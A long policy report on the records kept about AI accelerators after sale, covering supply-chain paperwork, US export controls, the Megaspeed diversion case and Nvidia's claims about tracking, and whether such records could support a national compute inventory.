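# What chip designers, server makers and distributors record about AI accelerators after sale, and whether those records could support a national compute inventory

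## How an accelerator reaches a data centre and who keeps records on the way

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres. An accelerator usually passes through several companies, often in several countries, between the factory and the data centre. Each company keeps its own records of whom it invoiced, where it sent the goods and which serial numbers the crates contained. It keeps these records to get paid, clear customs and honour warranties.

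Governments have other uses for these records. US export law now requires sellers to find out who will end up using an accelerator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international AI chip registry among possible policies, and argues for regulating computing power partly because it is easy to measure, report and verify. That claim is plausible for one chip on a test bench, but whether it holds for all the chips in a country depends on paperwork that half a dozen firms produced for other reasons.

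### From wafer to tenant

Nvidia uses other companies to make its chips. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as suppliers of its wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. The product changes hands first as a wafer, then as a packaged chip with its memory, then as a finished module or board. The paperwork consists of purchase orders, production and test records, and the contractors' invoices to Nvidia. The designer pays for each batch, so it knows how many units of each model exist and has a more complete view of the total than anyone later in the chain.

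Nvidia sells its data-centre products as modules, larger subsystems or whole racks; one Blackwell rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Its filings distinguish direct customers, who buy from Nvidia itself, from indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators, large cloud companies and some AI developers. Indirect customers include enterprises, public bodies and neoclouds, which are cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia reported that three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, more than half in total. Many of the eventual users get the products through at least one further sale, which Nvidia's own invoices do not cover.

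If the direct customer is a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte, it receives boards, commonly with eight accelerators on each, along with a commercial invoice (the price and who owes it) and a packing list (what each crate holds). It mounts the boards in servers with processors, memory and power supplies, and files a build record of which parts went into which machine. It then sells a server or a rack, and its invoice may well list the machine on a single line without listing the accelerators inside.

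A server maker may sell to the user through a distributor, and the distributor through a reseller. Each intermediary adds a purchase order, an invoice and often a form on which the buyer declares the end user. The server maker can ship directly to the user, so a distributor does not always handle the goods. When the goods cross a border, a freight forwarder or customs broker files an export declaration on one side and an import entry on the other. The import entry typically lists a tariff code, quantity, weight, value, and the names of the importer and consignee. It seldom lists serial numbers, and the tariff heading for data-processing machines covers servers both with and without accelerators.

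At the data centre, someone signs a delivery note, and the owner of the servers enters them in its asset register with their hall and rack position. A different company often owns the building and bills for floor space, power and cooling. The tenant, the last party in the chain, gets a contract, login credentials and a bill for the hours it used, but no hardware.

### Serial numbers

A serial number could link all these documents, but an accelerator can be recorded under more than one number. The manufacturer prints a serial number on the module or board, and Nvidia's management software can read that number from the company's data-centre products. The software also reports a separate identifier for the GPU, which is not printed on any label. The server maker then gives the finished machine its own number (Dell calls it a Service Tag), and a rack may get another.

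Packing lists usually identify servers by serial number. The server maker's build record shows which accelerator boards are inside each server, while the chip designer has a list of the boards it sold to that server maker. Unless the two companies exchange their lists, the designer cannot match a board to a server, and a customs officer who reads the serial number on a chassis cannot tell which boards should be inside. When a technician replaces a failed board, the build record is also wrong until someone corrects it.

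### Bill-to, ship-to and end user

Commercial paperwork distinguishes the party that gets the invoice (bill-to), the address that receives the goods (ship-to) and the party that will run them (end user). All three match in a small domestic sale, but they often differ in the accelerator trade. The hypothetical order below illustrates the consequences.

An American designer sells 100 boards with eight accelerators each, 800 in all, to an American server maker, and ships them to the server maker's plant in Taiwan. The server maker builds 100 servers and sells them to a distributor in Singapore, the bill-to party. The server maker then flies them directly to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, the ship-to address, on the distributor's instructions. The distributor has resold the servers to a cloud company in Australia, which rents space in the Johor building and runs the machines from Sydney. The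 cloud company is the end user, and it rents computing time to a tenant in yet another country.

| Company | What its own records contain | What it cannot see from them |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (US) | 800 accelerators by model and serial number, invoiced to the server maker, delivered to Taiwan | Which server holds which board, and where the servers went |
| Server maker (US) | 100 server numbers and the boards in each; the distributor's name; the Johor address; the declared end user | Whether the declared end user really runs the servers; any later move |
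| Distributor (Singapore) | Its purchase and its resale; the Australian buyer; a copy of the packing list | The goods, which never passed through its hands |
| Data-centre operator (Malaysia) | Date of arrival, space let, power drawn, the Australian customer's name | Often the model and number of accelerators inside the servers; the tenant |
| Cloud company (Australia) | Serial numbers, rack positions, tenants and their usage | Who stands behind a tenant, beyond what the tenant declares |
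| Tenant | Model and number of accelerators rented | The machines' address, beyond what the cloud company tells it |

Taiwan's customs service has an export declaration for this order, and Malaysia's has an import entry. Singapore's has no import entry because the servers never entered the country. A statistician who assigned the order's 800 accelerators to a country by the designer's customer would place them in the United States. Going by the server maker's invoice would place them in Singapore, by the end user's headquarters in Australia, and by the delivery address in Malaysia, where they are. Anyone who added the designer's sales to the server maker's would count the same chips twice. If someone trucked the servers out of Johor a week after delivery, the records of the designer, the server maker and the distributor would not change.

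Nvidia's sales figures show how much a country's share of revenue can differ depending on whether sales are sorted by billing or delivery location. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) put Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 22%, based on a recent quarterly statement. The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025) reported the company's explanation that its filings used bill-to rather than ship-to locations, and that many customers used Singapore entities to buy products destined for the United States and the West. In the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), given later that month, a minister told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and were mainly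 for large enterprises and the government.

Even the 1% figure does not measure how many accelerators reached Singapore, because it covers products that Nvidia itself sold. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) describes servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that Dell and Supermicro supplied to companies in Singapore and that then went to Malaysia. If Nvidia had invoiced the chips to the American server makers, the chips would probably fall outside both the 22% and the 1%. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination, and said "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

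Since the third quarter of its fiscal year 2026, Nvidia has instead sorted revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it has recast earlier years to match. Under this method, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for about 3% of revenue in fiscal year 2025, whereas Singapore alone had 22% of billings in one quarter of that year. The figures differ because the two methods assign the same sales to different countries. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may still differ from the headquarters. It estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwanese customers in fiscal year 2026 belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe, which implies that it has some information about its customers' customers, at least in aggregate.

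### Why the end user has mattered since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips to China. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that China was using such chips to improve military planning, autonomous military systems (for radar and jamming, among other tasks) and the design of nuclear and other weapons. US controls still apply when goods are resold, so a seller shipping to Malaysia had to ask whether Malaysia was the final destination. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Two identical servers in the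 same hall in Johor could now be subject to different rules if they belonged to different companies, so an invoice and a delivery address were no longer enough to establish whether a sale was lawful. The 2025 guidance therefore suggests that sellers record each customer's role in the transaction, the name and address of the end user, and the addresses of both delivery and installation.

Export controls still left a gap for renting. BIS had once advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in neighbouring countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, extends the controls to renting. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that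 a data centre in any country will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company from the restricted countries. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with US headquarters on condition of reporting, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. The rule therefore gives sellers a legal reason to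 ask who rents the chips, which their invoices do not show.

### What a national compute inventory has to contain

Export control deals with transactions, while a national compute inventory counts the accelerators in a country on a given date and records their type, location and holder. In a step towards such an inventory, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Import figures alone would not give the count, because they omit accelerators that have since left the country, broken or been scrapped.

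The quantity in a sales record depends on the unit counted. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. An invoice or customs entry for that sale could correctly list the quantity as 32. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the sale could also be counted as 2,304 GPUs, or as 4,608 pieces of silicon, since each Blackwell GPU has two in one package. The companies and governments contributing to an inventory have to agree on one unit before they add up their records.

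Type matters because accelerators differ greatly in speed and memory, so a total count is a poor measure of what a country can compute. The 2026 rule therefore sets its threshold in processing performance rather than number of chips. A description such as "GPU server" is too vague, and even careful accounts make mistakes about type. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), on a plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, mentions B300 chips in one line and B200 chips, a different model, in another.

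The inventory needs to record where the hardware physically is on the chosen date, whether that is a data hall, a distributor's warehouse or a repair shop. A ship-to address is evidence only of where the goods were once headed. Reports can also confuse where the machines are with where their users are. PC Gamer describes the 2,300 chips as having made their way to China, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* makes clear that the machines are in Jakarta and that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, rents them, so they belong in Indonesia's inventory.

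The Jakarta racks also show why an inventory needs more than one name to record "in whose hands" chips are. Indosat bought the servers and INF Tech uses them, and in other deals a lender or leasing company may hold title while a neocloud operates the servers. An inventory that recorded only the owner would leave out the party that decides what the chips compute. Under the much larger Malaysian plan, the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud would acquire about 36,000 chips for use by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. A count by territory would credit all of them to Malaysia and none to China, so governments comparing the computing power at each country's disposal would need the tenants' names as well as the addresses.

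## What Nvidia knows after a sale, and its claim that it cannot track chips

An inventory could start with Nvidia's own records, since the company knows how many of its accelerators exist and which direct customers bought them. Yet Nvidia has publicly claimed that it cannot track its products after it sells them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The article, published on 5 May 2025, neither quotes nor dates the statement, and Nvidia declined to comment for it. The claim could mean that Nvidia receives no live data on a chip's location, that it does not know its customers' customers, or that it has no records of a chip after the sale. An inventory for a single date could be made without live data, but only if someone can name the chips' holders.

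### The dispute over tracking

Reuters mentioned the claim in an article about legislation planned by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist. Foster wanted US regulators to require technology that checks whether chips are where their export licences allow. A chip would exchange signals with a secure server, and the delay would show roughly how far apart they were. Foster told Reuters the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed, and two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said Google already tracked its in-house AI chips.

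However, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not meet a provision of Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, requiring chipmakers to be able to locate their chips, according to former staffers. Nvidia reportedly said that the provision would require entirely new technology and that users could easily fake a location even then. The former staffers spoke to the news outlet Semafor, and their account is relayed in *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), an article on Semafor's findings reposted by Freedom Bunker.

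Meanwhile, by 1 August 2025, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it hoped to sell in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators, citing unnamed American experts, said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Two weeks later, after Reuters had reported that US authorities were hiding trackers in some server shipments, Nvidia denied any involvement (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia: 'We don't install secret tracking devices in our products'*). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to deny tracking in both countries, since it was resisting a new obligation in the US and had buyers to reassure in China. The denials may still be accurate, but they concern devices and signals, not the contents of Nvidia's invoices and customer files.

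### Testing the claim against what Nvidia holds

Nvidia plausibly had no live location data in the spring of 2025. Foster and the experts argued that the company could collect such data, but did not allege that it already did. Nvidia's claim that it "cannot" track chips is more doubtful. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), the chief executive's written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2026, says that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence, software that reports on accelerators after sale, to help detect smuggling. If the former staffers remembered correctly, Nvidia had said that tracking would require entirely new technology, then deployed at least a partial version in well under two years. Nvidia may still be right that users could fake a location.

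Live data would also miss chips that nobody has switched on yet. Huang told senators that Nvidia's chips usually reach data centres inside computers that often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Until a server is switched on, the only evidence of its location is the paperwork and what a visitor can see.

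Nvidia often does not know who its customers' customers are, because the form that names the end user goes to the server maker, not to Nvidia. Its claim of ignorance is less convincing for large buyers. Its filings show that it knows enough about the customers of its Taiwanese buyers to estimate what share of those sales ends up with American and European companies. It also certifies some cloud companies as "Nvidia Cloud Partners". These have included Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over possible diversion of chips to China. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*, a condensed version of press coverage, Huang testified that Nvidia vetted Megaspeed's engineering ability, its customer commitments from firms such as Alibaba, and the land, power and buildings available for its data centres. If that is right,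 Nvidia knew the operator, its planned sites and at least one prospective tenant before the chips left the factory, which is much more than a server maker's invoice typically contains. However, such vetting only establishes where the chips are supposed to go.

Nvidia has also resisted requirements to find out more about its customers. In January 2026 US officials were drafting conditions for exports of the H200, another Nvidia accelerator, to China. The draft would have required sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to vet every buyer ordering more than a few thousand. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The dispute was about how much Nvidia should have to ask,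 not how much it is able to learn. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 settled part of the dispute by requiring chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect ownership by anyone in China or the other restricted countries.

The broadest version of the claim, that Nvidia has no records after a sale, is false. The company keeps invoices to its direct customers and the serial numbers of the boards it sold them. If someone finds a board in the wrong country and reads its serial number, Nvidia should be able to name the direct customer and the date of sale. These records are of little use for finding who holds a board now. Support accounts can fill in some of the later history, because customers who register a product or report a fault usually give a name and often a site, but smugglers have good reason to avoid contacting support. Nvidia's staff also visit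 data centres, where they can compare the machines with the paperwork.

It is unclear how often Nvidia makes such comparisons. Teter told two House committees in a closed session on 2 December 2026 that he was not aware of any checks by Nvidia on H200 chips after they shipped to China, according to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman quoted in Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*. Meeks added that, by Teter's account, nobody had really been in charge of compliance, although employees had raised concerns about diversion through an internal hotline. This is one politician's summary of testimony that the public has not seen, but it is consistent with Huang's written statement, which describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags, all of which it can do before a chip ships. The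 statement lists a new chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence among recent changes. If Meeks's summary is accurate, Nvidia lacked knowledge about those H200s at least partly because it had not checked.

### Why revenue by country does not show where chips went

Nvidia's published sales figures cannot replace location records. For example, the sales billed to Singapore differ from the physical deliveries there. Lawful trade can produce such a gap, so a large share for Singapore is not evidence of smuggling. We also cannot infer from an ordinary-looking figure for another country that its chips stayed there.

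The figures for China have the same weakness. Reuters reported that China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At the time, Nvidia still sorted its sales by billing location. If a smuggler bought servers through a company in Malaysia and moved them to Shenzhen, the sale would stay under the country Nvidia had first billed, and the total for China would not rise.

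Megaspeed's purchases would have been hard to find in these tables too. Its subsidiaries imported the hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia. If Nvidia had invoiced the parent company, it would have counted the revenue under Singapore, both by billing address and by the headquarters method it adopted later. If a Taiwanese server maker had bought the chips and sold finished servers to Megaspeed, both methods would have put the sale under Taiwan. Malaysia or Indonesia would have appeared only under the billing method, and only if Nvidia had invoiced the local subsidiary directly. Reporters instead used import records from the destination countries to find out what Megaspeed had received.

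### Megaspeed, 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. In March 2023, 7Road sold it to a company in the British Virgin Islands, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business*. Alice Huang, a businesswoman not related to Jensen Huang, joined the board on 6 March, and the subsidiary became Megaspeed International the next day. She left the board that November but remained a senior figure. HeadTopics reports that Megaspeed's present Singapore owner bought it on 10 November, evidently of the same year, and that Megaspeed was certified as an Nvidia Cloud Partner on 14 November. An ownership check from the start of that month would have been out of date by the time of the certification. Ownership had just become more important because in October 2023 BIS had extended its licence requirement to companies anywhere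 with a Chinese parent.

According to HeadTopics, Megaspeed had brought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia by the second half of 2024, and sales rose sharply in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US rule requiring licences for AI chip sales around the world was due to take effect. (The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.) HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* describes Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in the region and cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion for imports by the company and its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025.

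The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia could identify direct sales from its own invoices, but might have to ask server makers and distributors about indirect ones. On 17 May, Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion, that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave these assurances within two weeks of the Reuters article on Nvidia's claim that it could not track its chips. If Nvidia could not follow a chip after sale, it would be expected to lack evidence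 of diversion even if diversion was happening.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. This was the month after the government's request for records, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Huang later gave a different reason, testifying that Nvidia employees had visited a Megaspeed data centre and that some staff there did not want them to examine the equipment, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The two accounts are compatible, since the government's request may well have prompted the visit, but the public record does not establish that it did.

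Later that summer Teter contacted the Commerce Department about the case. In the following months Nvidia gave the department an account of its business with Megaspeed that omitted sales of about 50,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Nvidia has said its outreach was meant to provide information and help stop illegal transshipment.

A shortfall of 50,000 chips would be large even for Megaspeed. The same reporting cites Malaysian trade records that show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. At that price, 50,000 chips would have cost about $2.2 billion, nearly half the value of everything Megaspeed is known to have imported. This estimate is rough because the missing chips were probably of several models at different prices.

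The reason for the gap matters more than its exact size. Nvidia may have searched its own invoices and missed servers that reached Megaspeed through other sellers, which would lend some support to its claim that it does not know its customers' customers. It may have searched for the name Megaspeed and missed affiliates with other names, such as the Malaysian company Speedmatrix. Or it may have had the information and left it out. Either of the first two explanations would be a serious problem for an inventory even if every company were honest, because Nvidia would have miscounted one named customer's chips by tens of thousands.

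The November 2025 imports also show that a designer's "no sell" list may accomplish little by itself. Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June, yet trade records show GB300s arriving five months later. A server maker or distributor with chips in stock could have kept supplying Megaspeed unless Nvidia had told it to stop. The machines could also have come from an affiliate or been ordered before the ban. Nvidia's invoices alone would not show which of these happened.

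In the same month, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia had by then visited Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, and had met with enough reluctance on one visit to stop selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia could properly have claimed only that it had found no diversion among the machines it was allowed to see. It is unclear whether Huang was aware of that limit when he gave the interview. He later testified that he learned of the "no sell" listing some time after it happened and could not recall when.

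Hardware also moved between Megaspeed and related firms after the original sales. Using trade data from the risk intelligence platform Sayari, The Straits Times found 105 entries for VFO International Group, a Hong Kong firm that Alice Huang owned and that supplied Nvidia-branded networking equipment and other computer parts. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary is the buyer in 90 of the entries, dated from May 2024 to February 2026, and Speedmatrix is the buyer in ten. In another 13 entries, VFO is the buyer and the Indonesian subsidiary is the seller. One consignment can produce several entries, so these are not counts of shipments, and a buyer's Hong Kong address does not prove that the goods went to Hong Kong. The newspaper does not report that any of the equipment was accelerators. If accelerators did move this way, Nvidia would have had no invoice for the transfer.

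On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. A Commerce official said all six had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to the final rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The rule contains no finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. Licence applications for the seven companies now face a presumption of denial.

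The list also shows that names can be hard to match across records. It places a company called PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company, and The Straits Times calls a firm with almost the same name Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Anyone adding up Megaspeed's imports would have to find out whether these are one company or two, and which country the machines are in.

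### Huang's testimony to the Senate

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, a hearing covered in The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). He had resigned as chief executive three weeks earlier, and Nvidia's board had reinstated him on the day of the Entity List announcement.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, conceded publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his defence, he pointed to the length of the supply chain. Nvidia's chips go into other companies' computers, which pass to clouds and data centres, and The Korea Times quotes him as saying that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road", by "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia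 was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press, like everyone else. His written statement makes a narrower claim, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Nvidia could meet that standard while knowing very little about where its chips went, because the standard depends on what the company believed.

Nvidia's defence is a fair description of the trade. A designer that sells boards to a server maker does lose track of most of them, and no American company can search a warehouse in Malaysia without its owner's consent. The defence is weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia dealt with the company directly, regardless of who invoiced it. Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a partner, assessed its sites and prospective customers, and sent its own staff to look at the machines. The defence would apply better to anyone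 who may have bought from Megaspeed.

Huang was most specific in his testimony when he described the visits. He said that Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed and at some point got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", after which Teter put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. He also said that the visits had produced nothing to substantiate the concerns about diversion, according to International Business Times' *Warren Accuses Jensen Huang of Lying to Investors*. Both statements can be true. Inspectors who open most of the boxes in a warehouse and find the right servers can safely extend that result to the rest if the boxes were chosen at random, but not if the owner chose them.

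The senators did not accept that Nvidia had been unable to detect the smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Huang whether he was the only chief executive in the world who did not read front-page stories about his own business, since newspapers had been reporting the smuggling when he denied it. She also challenged his earlier claim to know the location of every chip Nvidia had made. That claim is very hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it cannot track them. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that his statements had been truthful. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document relating to the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

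Some of the disagreement was over who at Nvidia was supposed to know. Huang had told House members two days earlier that Teter was really in charge of compliance, and Teter told them the next day that he was not. Outside investigators who ask the company for records may also have trouble finding out who is responsible. Different departments could hold the invoices, partner files, visit reports and hotline complaints, and Nvidia's answer would then depend on whether anyone had combined them.

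On the day of the hearing, nobody had proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was continuing, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. According to HeadTopics, Bloomberg had cited filings with Chinese regulators in reporting that Chinese firms linked to Megaspeed installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. Those chips could have come from another supplier, so the filings alone would not prove that Megaspeed's own imports had left Malaysia or Indonesia.

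Investigators could test that more directly by comparing the serial numbers of every accelerator sold to Megaspeed, by any seller, with those of the machines in its data centres. Bloomberg found 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's disclosure, which casts doubt on the list of sales, and Nvidia's staff did not get to open some boxes, which leaves a gap in the count of machines.

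## How distributors and other sellers check their customers

Every company that sold to Megaspeed had reason to ask who owned it and where its machines would run. Sellers call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term borrowed from banking. For accelerators, the server maker or distributor usually does this check because it deals with the buyer. The resulting file may be the only commercial record that contains both the end user's name and the address where the machines will run, and an inventory needs both.

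US export law prohibits certain sales without a licence, and it forbids sellers to go ahead with a sale when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Sellers investigate their customers to avoid breaking these rules, but the law does not prescribe one standard check. BIS guidance issued on 13 May 2025 recommends particular questions, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes some of them compulsory.

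### The steps of a check

Suppose the Singapore distributor in the earlier example is about to sell 100 servers, containing 800 accelerators, to the Australian cloud company that rents space in Johor. It would start with the buyer's registration papers and trace the shareholdings up to the ultimate parent. BIS recommends asking any new customer for its business licence and checking whether it was incorporated after October 2022, when the first chip controls began. These checks are only recommendations, but the seller needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is, so it must identify the parent to know whether the sale is lawful.

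Some sellers may have thought this requirement had lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing an earlier worldwide licensing rule in May 2025. In its guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences in such cases. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) concludes that exporters cannot rely on the recipient's location alone, even if the recipient is in Singapore or Malaysia.

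Next, the distributor compares the names of the buyer, its owners, the freight company and the end user with lists of restricted parties. The US government combines its main lists, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list, in one searchable Consolidated Screening List. The law restricts dealings with listed parties whether or not the seller has searched for them, so sellers almost have to search. BIS also recommends comparing addresses, since a company at or near a listed party's address may be the same business under another name. A search soon goes out of date. For example, a search for Megaspeed on the Entity List on 22 November 2026 would have found nothing, but the Commerce Department added the company the next day.

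The buyer then fills in an end-user statement. BIS suggests that the buyer state whether it will use the goods itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out their computing power. The buyer should also promise not to pass the goods on for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction, and to impose the same export conditions on its own customers. An identifiable person should sign and date the form. BIS presents the statement as good practice and does not intend its suggestions to replace forms that already work for a seller. It asks for a list of the items by export-control category but not for serial numbers, so the seller has to attach the packing list for anyone to match the statement to particular machines later.

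BIS treats an installation address as a warning sign if it is unknown or belongs to a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company. A home address is suspicious if the order is too large for personal use and the buyer offers no other site. A consignee such as a mail centre or freight forwarder is also suspicious, because its ordinary business gives it no need for large numbers of AI chips. The Johor address should pass, because it is a working data centre.

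The distributor can also ask whether the site has enough power and cooling. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 similar servers would need up to about a megawatt, excluding cooling. BIS recommends that sellers get written attestation from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run that type of server. It prefers that sellers also visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the attestation.

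The recommendation to obtain an attestation applies to data centres of any size. BIS separately recommends that sellers evaluate whether a data centre could run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A site at or above 10 megawatts merits additional scrutiny because it could give Chinese companies access to large numbers of chips for training AI models. Ten megawatts can power roughly 1,000 H100 servers, or 8,000 GPUs, so the Johor order would be far below that level.

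Someone at the distributor then has to approve or refuse the sale, usually a compliance officer in a large company, since a salesperson may lose a commission if the order falls through. A warning sign does not prohibit the sale, but the seller has to investigate it and should record why the explanation was good enough. In a policy statement issued on the same day as the guidance, BIS (2025) says that sellers may not "self-blind", or avoid a licence requirement by declining to find out the facts. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can be liable without being certain.

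Finally, the distributor files the papers. US export regulations require companies to keep records of export transactions for five years after the export, or after any later re-export or diversion they know of. Nvidia's customers began receiving H100s in late 2022, so sellers can legally start discarding the oldest H100 records in late 2027, when many of the chips could still be running.

### How much the red flags can catch

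Of the 11 "red flags" in BIS's guidance, several concern addresses and two concern the buyer's purchasing history. One of those two applies to a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to a customer that had, but whose purchases increased significantly afterwards. Demand for accelerators rose so fast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that one of these two flags must apply to most of the world's buyers, including nearly every neocloud.

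A flag that applies to almost every customer does little to distinguish smugglers from honest companies. Suppose a distributor has 200 new cloud customers, and five of them are fronts for smugglers. If the history flags apply to all five fronts and 190 of the honest companies, a flagged customer has about a 2.6% chance of being a front, compared with 2.5% before the check. The distributor has to rely on more specific signs, such as a company having almost no online presence or a website whose English and Chinese versions don't match.

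A smuggler who has read the guidance can remove many of these signs cheaply. They can commission a website, rent a proper office, and buy a dormant company incorporated in 2015. Power and cooling are harder to fake because a seller can ask for the electricity contract or visit the data centre, so a shell company without one should fail that part of the check.

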